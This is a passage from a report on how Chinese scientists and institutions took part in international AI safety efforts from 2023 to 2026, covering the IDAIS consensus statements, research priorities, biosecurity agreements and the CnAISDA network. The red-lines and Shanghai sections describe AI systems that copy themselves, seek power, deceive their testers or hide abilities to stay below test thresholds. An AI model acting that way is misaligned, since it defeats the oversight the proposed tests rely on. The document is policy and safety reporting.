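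Zhang Bo, a veteran scientist at Tsinghua, had thought real AI was still far off, yet Logogram counts him among the scientists who speak up most about safety. He may have revised his estimate after ChatGPT. He may also have concluded that AI can be dangerous long before it is "real", which is roughly what Zeng told the Security Council.

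## What have Chinese and foreign scientists agreed in joint statements and reports since 2023?

Chinese and foreign scientists have agreed that the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and that developers should have to show a regulator that such systems are safe before releasing them. They have also listed behaviours that no AI system should have. Most of these agreements appear in five statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Chinese scientists also co-wrote an article in *Science*, advised on two international reports, helped set research priorities in Singapore and joined a UN scientific panel. None of these texts is binding, but some of their ideas have since appeared in official Chinese documents.

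### Five statements

FAR.AI, an American AI safety non-profit, organised the first meeting together with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation in England, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, has run the later meetings with local partners. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Russell convened the first meeting, and all four also signed the 2026 statement in London.

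| Meeting | Main claim | New requests | Chinese signatories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | AI may threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades" | Governments: register powerful models and be able to shut them down. Developers: spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | 4 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control could be catastrophic "within our lifetimes" | Governments: enforce five red lines, using access to markets as leverage. Developers: prove that systems will not cross them | 13 |
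| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time" | Governments: plan jointly for emergencies and fund ways to check safety claims. Developers: submit a full safety case for the most capable models | 12 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some AI systems "already" undermine their makers' control | Governments: agree on red lines that others can verify. Developers: build systems that are safe by design | 15 |
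| London, April 2026 | People with few resources will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities "within the next year" | Governments: make testing and delayed release a legal duty. Developers: check users' identities and keep dangerous biology out of training data | At least 2 |

The last column counts people with posts in mainland China. The figures for the first four meetings follow the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, except that the Venice figure adds Zhang Ya-Qin, a convener missing from that list. The London figure includes only Yao and Zhang, and the full number is almost certainly higher.

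The number of Chinese signatories rose sharply when BAAI co-hosted the second meeting, in Beijing. People from Chinese companies signed for the first time, including Zhang Peng, head of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic signed in Beijing, although Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai.

The Shanghai list includes two people from the state think tank CAICT, which evaluates models and helps write standards. They are less well known abroad than Yao or Fu Ying, but closer to the people who write China's rules. The list does not include Zeng Yi, who signed the first three statements, or anyone from BAAI. The choice of signatories seems to depend a good deal on the host.

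### Ditchley Park and the registration of models

The Ditchley statement went further than the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed a day later. Its signatories thought AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether. They also raised a less common concern, that AI could weaken existing institutions even if it worked as intended.

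The signatories wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and modified versions. Governments can do little about dangerous models they don't know exist, and in 2023 most had no such register. The signatories also wanted governments to be able to shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies, but did not explain how this would work for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

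The Center for Human-Compatible AI published English and Chinese versions, which differ in small ways. In English, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that a system will not cross a red line. In Chinese, they must prove it to get the regulator's approval, which sounds more like a licence. The English text describes AI safety as a "global public good", an economist's term for something that benefits everyone but that no single country has enough reason to pay for. The 2023 Chinese text calls it only a "common interest" of the world. By the Venice meeting, the Chinese translation also used the economist's term.

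### The Beijing red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which scientists agreed on in Beijing, lists five red lines. The signatories described the list as incomplete.

- **Copying or improving itself.** No AI system should do either without explicit human approval and assistance, and this includes building new systems as capable as itself. A system that has copied itself elsewhere is much harder to shut down. The exception for human approval is large, however, because it allows a company to use AI to build better AI as long as staff sign off on the work.
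- **Seeking power.** No system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence. This is the vaguest of the five, and probably the hardest to test, because nobody has settled how much influence is undue for a system that already manages money or gives advice to millions.
- **Helping to develop weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers can measure this fairly directly, by giving the same task to people with and without the model and comparing the results.
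- **Carrying out cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. A criminal who directs an AI system through an attack step by step falls outside this wording.
- **Deceiving its makers.** No system should be able consistently to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

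The other four rules depend on the rule on deception, because regulators would find violations mainly through tests, and a system that can fool the tests can hide a violation of any rule. The Peking University team had raised much the same problem in 2021.

The signatories also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Each country would register models and training runs above a threshold and adopt rules that matched a global standard. International auditors would check those rules, and only countries that passed would have access to global markets. The proposal resembles some trade rules and could work without a world regulator. But it would require the US and Chinese governments to accept outside judgment of their own regulators, and neither has shown much willingness to do so.

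On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers wrote that account and it does not name the officials, so it shows little more than that the officials heard the proposal.

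### Venice on proof and verification

A red line is of little use unless someone can tell when a system is near it. In Venice the scientists worked on that problem, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is the longest and most technical of the first three texts. The signatories' plan for developers, which they called a Safety Assurance Framework, works roughly like this:

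1. Scientists and governments agree on early-warning thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line.
2. Developers test their models regularly. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing.
3. For a model above them, the developer must submit a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the whole design is safe, of the kind that engineers already write in other dangerous industries.
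4. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. A government could require experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it.
5. Monitoring continues after release, and automatic checks shut the model down if someone uses it outside the conditions that the safety case assumed.

Two versions of the text have circulated. In the AGORA database's copy, a safety case is a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. In the version printed in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, in the magazine Noema, it only has to show transparently that the probability of harm is low. The versions also differ on funding for independent research. In Gardels's version the figure is a third of all spending on AI research and development, the share the scientists had asked of developers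 in their Ditchley and Beijing statements, while AGORA's copy has "a significant fraction". The signatories may have softened the wording on money and tightened the wording on proof, but it isn't clear which version came first. Nobody can yet write a convincing quantitative safety case for a frontier model, and the signatories themselves wrote that the science of controlling such systems did not exist.

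The third part of the Venice proposal concerns trust between governments. A country that limits its own AI developers will want more than a promise that its rivals are doing the same. The scientists therefore asked governments and philanthropists to fund research on verification, or ways of checking a claim about an AI system without learning its secrets. They suggested independent audits, software that records what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Governments would first use these methods to check companies at home, and later might use them to check each other's declarations about large training runs.

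Verification through mechanisms that run on chips is the most original idea in the five statements and also the furthest from use. Chinese owners had stopped reporting new supercomputers to the public rankings two years earlier, and the United States was restricting exports of the chips the mechanisms would need. The signatories pointed out that governments have verified arms agreements during worse disputes. However, inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is training.

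Gardels compared the dialogues with the Pugwash Conferences and called the Venice text the "first-ever consensus" between leading scientists from East and West on common ground for regulating AI. "First-ever" is an overstatement, since many of the same people had agreed on the red lines in Beijing six months earlier. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting.

### Shanghai on deception

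In July 2025 the scientists met in Shanghai, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory as partners, and mostly discussed deception by AI. Earlier signatories had treated AI that resists control as a future danger, but the scientists in Shanghai wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to work against their makers' attempts to keep them safe and under control, and gave examples.

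Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) interpreted the statement's change of tense as a sign of greater urgency, while noting that much of the statement repeated earlier ones. Concordia AI was not a neutral observer, since its head, Brian Tse, was among the signatories. Its interpretation still seems right, because evidence that systems deceive their testers weakens the scheme the scientists had proposed in Venice, which relied on tests to decide which models needed a safety case. A model that hides an ability could stay below the threshold for needing one.

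The Shanghai signatories kept the demand for safety assurance and added a call for behavioural red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also called for research on systems that are "safe by design", so that developers would not have to train a model first and then try to correct what it had learned. Such research may take many years, and companies have little reason to wait for it.

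Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but is not on the published list of signatories, though two of his researchers are. The scientists again presented their text to senior officials and company executives. Around the same time, Hinton met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group of 24. The official summary of the meeting mentions balancing development with safety but does not name any specific risk, so it is hard to know whether they discussed deception.

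### London on cyberattacks and biology

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, with an Oxford University institute as co-host. According to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), participants discussed how to prevent AI-enabled attacks that could harm whole societies. The signatories focused on "non-state actors", from terrorist groups to individuals acting alone.

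They expected such people, even with minimal resources, to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and thought some damage was now likely. As evidence, they noted that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They mainly asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, through "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". A delay gives defenders time to repair the weaknesses a model can find. The scientists also wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access and check other users' identities, and countries to share signs of misuse.

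The signatories addressed biology second, with a slower timetable. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from well below PhD experts to above them on tasks such as planning experiments and solving laboratory problems, and that by mid-2025 such systems could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. They asked governments to require companies that make genetic material to screen DNA orders. They also wanted oversight in tiers, like the levels that govern laboratories handling dangerous germs.

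The request that would burden Chinese companies most concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. The signatories wanted frontier developers of such models to study and adopt ways of removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, because a company cannot recall a model after releasing it. In July 2026 Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI, as Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted in DigiChina's *Forum*. Schaefer also expected stricter testing before release, which would partly meet the London request.

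Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an announcement about preventing AI-driven attacks from harming society on a large scale, contains the consensus text in both English and Chinese. The closing appeal has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake" in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. The mismatch doesn't affect the recommendations, but the official translation of a consensus text should have the same numbers.

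### Why the subject changed

One possible reason, based on the dates in the table, is that in less than three years the scientists went from describing a danger of the coming decades to one they expected within twelve months. They turned to cyberattacks in 2026 because AI systems had become good at them. The London text cites a lot of recent evidence, whereas the Ditchley text relied mostly on forecasts.

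Politics was probably a reason too. The London signatories asked the United States and China "in particular" to work together against criminals and terrorists, whom both governments already oppose. They did not discuss cyberattacks by states, although both governments have offensive cyber forces. They also dropped the earlier complaint about "reckless competition" between developers and the call for a third of research spending to go to safety. An official in Beijing or Washington could accept most of the London text without conceding anything to the rival government, but not the Beijing text, which called for international audits.

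There is good evidence that the scientists were still worried about loss of control. The London signatories described the cyber threat as a warning of the risks ahead, including losing control of more autonomous systems. Eleven days after the meeting ended, Xue Lan and Max Tegmark spoke in Washington at an event on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

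Concordia AI monitors the risks of leading models, and its newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The London signatories therefore focused on misuse, the more urgent problem, and said least about loss of control, where developers were making the least progress.

### The article in *Science*

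In October 2023, the same month as the Ditchley meeting, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi posted an article with Bengio, Hinton and others. *Science* published it in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the day before the second AI safety summit opened in Seoul.

The article shares several proposals with the IDAIS statements, including the one-third share for safety and developers' duty to prove that their systems are safe. It explains in more detail why these are needed, estimating that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. It says governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. Until such rules exist, it says, companies should announce in advance what they will do if a model reaches a given level of danger.

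Two Chinese government advisers co-wrote a call to halt development, published in a leading American journal. Their co-authorship is stronger evidence of Chinese scientists' views than a signature on a petition, because co-authors can argue over each sentence. The article also reached scientists who would not have read a declaration from a private meeting.

### Reports on the evidence and on research

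Governments at Bletchley Park had also commissioned a scientific report, which Bengio chairs and the British government publishes. Editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers on both, and Zeng sat on the panel of experts nominated by governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes all three in its author list, though their job was to advise the writers and comment on drafts, not to write the main text.

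The report summarises research and does not recommend policy, so Chinese experts could support it without endorsing red lines or licensing. It reflects less substantive agreement than the IDAIS texts, but more countries take part, and a government that nominated an expert will find it awkward to dismiss the findings later.

A 2025 conference in Singapore produced the first Singapore Consensus, a list of safety research that scientists from rival countries thought worth doing. Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin helped organise the conference. Researchers met on 18 and 19 May 2026 for the second edition, and Singapore AISI published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in July. Its steering committee included five people from Chinese institutions: Xue, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse.

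The priorities range from assessing risks, with a separate heading for loss of control, to building systems that people can trust. One topic is secure places to test models, which the Venice plan would require. Companies and countries can share much of this work because a better test for dangerous behaviour does little to help a rival build a stronger model. Some of the work could help rivals more, since research that makes systems more reliable also makes them more useful.

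The UN, which has the widest membership of all, set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through its General Assembly in 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and it issued its first report in 2026. Two of the members are Chinese. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes their backgrounds as closer to AI in industry, helping countries build up their own AI, and running institutions than to studying extreme risk. The panel therefore drew on a different part of the Chinese AI world than IDAIS did.

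The scientists' main concern is safety, which is not the main concern of the governments they hope to persuade. Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the summer of 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

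### A narrower agreement on biology

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) reached a much smaller agreement in February 2026. NTI is an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, and CACDA is its partner in a Track 2 dialogue. Experts from both countries had met in Beijing in November 2025, and the two co-chairs, Jaime Yassif and Dai Huaicheng, signed the agreement, NTI reported.

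The *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity* makes seven requests of the international community, two of which directly concern AI. The co-chairs asked for joint assessment of biological risks, including those where AI meets the life sciences, and for investment in technical safeguards for AI tools that biologists use. They also called for compulsory screening of DNA orders and of the customers who place them, "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". That phrase lets each country write its own rules, but refusing an order in one country does less good if the customer can place it in the other.

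In their firmest sentence, the co-chairs reaffirmed a shared view that scientists should never create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Immune systems might not recognise these organisms. No IDAIS text has a prohibition as plain as this, perhaps because nobody is yet making money from mirror life and neither country would have to give up anything it already has.

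Other Chinese scientists have also taken up the subject. Yao, Zeng, Tse and Zhang Weiwen, who works at a biosafety centre at Tianjin University, signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, a broader warning about AI and biology with more than 40 signatories from many countries. Two months after the NTI–CACDA agreement, the London signatories also made compulsory DNA screening an "immediate priority". Screening may be the easiest proposal in these texts for governments to adopt, since it applies to a few companies that sell a physical product.

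### Does it matter that the texts bind no one?

The usual objection to these declarations is that they have little effect, because scientists cannot commit their governments and companies can ignore red lines they did not draw. The record of companies supports this. Zhipu AI's head signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and in May the company joined the Seoul commitments, under which developers promised to publish the risk levels at which they would hold back a model. In 2025 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled those commitments, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. By September 2026 Concordia AI was reporting a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which is closer to what the London signatories intended.

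The UN panel is the best example of advice that led to a new institution. The UN advisory body on which Zeng sat recommended such a panel in 2024, and governments created it a year later. But unlike IDAIS, the advisory body had an official mandate.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the Shanghai conference released in July 2025, is a weaker case. It includes emergency response, sharing of information about threats, and shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. The Venice signatories had asked for similar things ten months earlier, but these ideas are common in international regulation. Concordia AI also pointed out that the central government did not issue the plan directly and that no public body was responsible for carrying it out. The arms control white paper of November 2025 has more authority because China's cabinet issued it. According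 to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it contains a warning that risks from AI combined with dual-use chemicals were "increasingly prominent". However, China's arms control officials could have reached that conclusion without help from computer scientists.

The language of loss of control spread furthest. Xi mentioned the risk in Shanghai in July 2026 and called for an early warning system. In the DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS described this as his first known mention of loss of control specifically for AI. Arcesati doubted that he meant what safety researchers mean by the term, because a Party journal had just described human control more broadly, as keeping human judgement and power in an age of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful" shift, but left open whether it was strategic or opportunistic.

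It is also uncertain whether the IDAIS scientists deserve the credit. Zheng Nanning, a former university president who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July that systems in charge of their own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He had not spoken publicly on the subject before, and he is not on any of the first four IDAIS lists. So the leadership had at least one adviser of its own who took the danger seriously. The dialogues may have influenced him, or he and the IDAIS scientists may have drawn on the same research.

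Domestic regulation has moved in the same direction. TC260's 2024 standard did not list loss of control among its 31 risks, but in September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. The London text had included both five months earlier. This timing is consistent with scientists having influenced officials but does not prove it, since new models also gave officials their own reasons to flag these risks.

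No government has adopted the five red lines as law. In 2025, more than 200 researchers and former heads of state publicly asked governments to set binding limits by the end of 2026. Official talks between Washington and Beijing began in 2026, but their prospects are modest. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hoped the two governments might define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and use by non-state actors, a list close to the London agenda. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes him and concludes that even this is more than the next phase of talks can reasonably deliver.

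## Which Chinese institutions joined after 2023, and what did they add?

Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the state think tank CAICT did most to widen Chinese participation beyond a handful of well-known professors. They mainly added regular tests of AI models and staff to organise meetings, which a professor working alone cannot easily supply. In February 2025 eight institutions, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, though neither it nor any of the four organisations is a regulator.

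### Four organisations and their work

Concordia AI is the only one of the four outside the state system. Its head, Brian Tse, was at Bletchley Park in 2023, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng joined the writing team of the first International AI Safety Report. Since then the organisation has mainly organised meetings. On 5 July 2024 it held a forum on frontier safety at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, where Bengio spoke alongside Zhang Ya-Qin, Gao Wen and Zeng. In July 2025 it held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with partners from Tsinghua, Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment, and the same group met again in early 2026 alongside the Munich Security Conference. Both workshops dealt with the emergency planning that scientists in Venice had asked governments for.

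Concordia AI has also started to test models itself. On 19 July 2026 it launched the second version of its platform for monitoring the risks of leading models, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Much of what English readers know about the other three organisations comes from Concordia AI's newsletter, so a fairly small organisation has a large influence on how foreigners see Chinese work on safety.

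Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed developer of large models. Its researchers published on safety in 2023, but its public role dates from July 2024, when its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed a "45-degree law" at WAIC. Zhou wants developers to match every gain in capability with a gain in safety, which would trace a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. He also suggested yellow lines as warnings and red lines beyond them. The rule is hard to apply because nobody has a common unit for capability and safety.

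A year later Zhou proposed five levels of AI with a safety standard for each. A system at the fourth level, which could outperform 99 percent of human experts in many fields, would need some ability to reflect on its own behaviour. The laboratory also published a risk framework with Concordia AI and began work on formal verification, or proving mathematically that a program does what it should.

The laboratory's most practical contribution is probably OpenCompass, a system for running hundreds of benchmarks on language and multimodal models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays for the Asia Society, Paul Triolo argues that laboratories which train large models make better testers, because their engineers know what goes on inside a model, how safety training changes its abilities, and how test questions can leak into training data.

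Triolo also sees a drawback in that the laboratory would be judging its own competitors. Although it has much of the skill of a national testing institute, he finds little public evidence that it can legally demand early access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision.

Zeng launched the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) in September 2024. Singer and colleagues say it functions like an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing, and it appears to carry out safety tests on Chinese models. Its ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests and risk categories, covers AI agents, AI in science, robots, and catastrophic and existential risks. Triolo sees a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the testing infrastructure, while Zeng's institute and Tsinghua work out which risks to test for and why. This describes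 where each puts most of its effort, though Tsinghua also builds tests and Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its own list of risks.

CAICT had worked on the subject longest. It published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, when few people outside specialist circles discussed AI safety in the current sense. It is overseen by the industry ministry and works with an industry alliance that collects voluntary safety commitments from companies. CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024 and released a second version in February 2026, which Concordia AI called the most comprehensive overhaul so far. Its new categories include deception, loss of control, model self-awareness, and misuse in dangerous fields.

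The new list of benchmark categories sets out what CAICT plans to test. Its published results had narrowed in 2025 to hallucinations and the security of coding models, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the list. CAICT also publishes results without naming the models, so outsiders cannot tell from the results which company has a problem. Brookings reports that at the United Nations meetings in Geneva in July 2026, CAICT invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods of testing foundation models.

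Two of the four organisations now work together on national standards. On 20 March 2026 TC260, the committee behind China's 2024 rules for chatbots, announced a working group on AI safety chaired by Zhou. Wei Kai of CAICT is one of his four deputies. The other three come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry, and a government centre that evaluates IT security.

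At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results. The priorities that TC260 published a few days later include AI agents, chatbots that imitate people, and data protection, but have no separate heading for frontier risk. A scientist who worries about extreme risk now leads the drafting, and most of the deputies come from cybersecurity and policing.

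### How CnAISDA came about

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first public sign that China might follow came in June 2024, when Max Tegmark raised the subject on a panel at BAAI's yearly conference in Beijing and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month.

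In July the Communist Party's leadership held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years. The leaders adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" but did not say which risks they meant. They listed the goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official commentary mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, that the goal required research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

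Although none of this was an order to set up an institute, some people took it as a sign that the top leadership might now treat frontier safety as a priority, and organisations began competing to become China's AI safety institute. A Shanghai group with a name much like that of Zeng's institute started in July, and Beijing-AISI followed in September. Websites also appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes one that was already online in September 2024. It had the same Chinese name that CnAISDA later used, but listed no people or organisations behind it. That month Zeng also showed a slide at the United Nations with almost the same name on it.

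China had not yet announced an AI safety institute in November 2024, when the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network had ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. China was not a member, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. Observers guessed privately that Chinese ministries had been slow to agree, that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or that Beijing feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. More than one of these explanations may be true, and DigiChina leaves the question open.

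China launched CnAISDA on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its English website had appeared shortly before the summit. Xue Lan introduced CnAISDA, Andrew Yao gave a keynote speech, and Fu Ying presented it at another event in Paris. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the summit as Xi Jinping's special representative, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). China had sent only a vice minister to the Bletchley summit.

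### A network with two names

CnAISDA's eight founders are:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- three state-backed laboratories: BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads;
- two think tanks under the industry ministry: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

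Singer and colleagues were most surprised by CCID, which has done little work on AI but coordinates more than twenty industry bodies, including the semiconductor association. They suggest it might provide administrative support, or argue for development among members who mostly care about safety.

Beijing-AISI and the similarly named Shanghai group are both missing from the list. Zeng himself is among the experts on CnAISDA's website, since he also works at the Institute of Automation. Singer and colleagues say that organising CnAISDA as a network let the government avoid choosing a winner among the rivals. It seems also to have let the founders include a rival's best-known scientist without recognising his institute.

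In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research team or budget for the network, and its telephone number and address were both at Tsinghua. AI Frontiers described it similarly later that year. The network's website was only in English, which suggests that its main audience was foreign.

By comparison, the British institute had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. The British government created it as a new public body, and it tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice carry out a cyberattack. It also does its own research, for example on safety cases. CnAISDA's members can do some of these things, but the network itself represents them abroad and advises the government. It is structured more like the Canadian, French and Indian institutes, which also join up existing organisations, though its stated concern with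 catastrophic risk is closer to that of the original British institute.

The Chinese name means roughly "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", while the usual English name puts safety first, drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home, and perhaps to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The first reason sounds plausible, but the founders were not very consistent. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance put "development" first in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published in English the day after the launch, and Fu's article in English has "network". The safety-first order may have been a deliberate choice that not everyone knew about yet.

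The proposals CnAISDA presented in Paris also differ between English and Chinese. In English, the founders want scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In Chinese, they want only early warning of such systems, which can be a matter of opinion, whereas an inspector could check a fixed threshold. The English wording matches what Yao and Xue had signed in Venice five months earlier. Both versions mention existential risk, which is strong language for a body that claims government support.

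### What CnAISDA has done since Paris

CnAISDA held its first large public event, a three-hour session on development and safety, at WAIC in July 2025. There Huo Fupeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, said that the institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which until then only its members had claimed. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had named the commission, China's economic planning agency, as a possible sponsor. Huo's remark is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. If they are right, the network's sponsor is a ministry whose main job is growth, rather than the internet regulator or the science ministry.

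At the same session Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Yu runs a think tank that tests models for the industry ministry, so his warning is evidence that the concern had spread beyond scientists like Yao and Bengio, who were expected to raise it.

A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held another event during WAIC, a closed-door evening discussion of frontier safety and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance reports in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) that Yao named the main dangers as misuse, loss of control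 over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means that people lose the habit of thinking for themselves. Other speakers presented safety benchmarks and a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is.

That account lists the same members as in Paris. The writer says that CnAISDA represents China and will strengthen exchanges with foreign institutes, but mentions no staff, budget or joint tests with them. The discussion included the "positioning and role" of AI safety institutions, so the members may still have been deciding what CnAISDA was for. BAAI's addition to the US Entity List in March 2025 probably made cooperation with Americans harder.

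### From guest to host

Chinese scientists were guests at Bletchley Park and in Paris, and in San Francisco their institutions were not members. At the World AI Conference (WAIC), China was the host. Shanghai's city government founded the conference in 2018 with central government backing (Jamestown Foundation, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, 2026), but for years it drew mostly Chinese visitors. No official as senior as the premier attended before 2024.

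Premier Li Qiang opened the conference that July and again in 2025. In 2024 the government added a meeting of ministers from other countries, and one of that year's three main forums was on global AI governance. In 2025 more than 1,500 guests came from over 30 countries and regions, according to Xinhua's *Bridging global intelligence divide* (2025). Geoffrey Hinton attended on what seems to have been his first visit to China, and met a vice minister of science. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Eric Schmidt also took part.

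The CnAISDA session in 2025 was the first main WAIC session to have safety as an explicit subject. Across the whole programme, however, Concordia AI counted only 16 forums on safety and governance, up from 15 the year before. The official summary of that year's ministers' meeting gave safety little emphasis. The science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies and the gap between rich and poor countries as major challenges. Shanghai opened a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at the same conference, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes the center's work as capacity building and coordinating policy.

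Xi attended the conference in person for the first time in 2026. Officials had announced more than 1,400 guests and 140 forums, so it was probably about the same size as before, but its political rank was much higher. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and Guterres spoke at the opening, but no head of a major Western government did.

Safety was the second of Xi's four main points, after openness and development, and his speech was the most senior endorsement AI safety had received in China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026) summarises his call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the same passage, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase China often uses to criticise American export controls.

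The scientists had their own sessions, including Concordia AI's forum on frontier and agentic safety. Participants included Bengio, Xue, Zhou, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, and one topic was self-improving AI. Brian Tse told Sixth Tone that people in China were talking more about cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, and that many experts thought threats were growing faster than defences.

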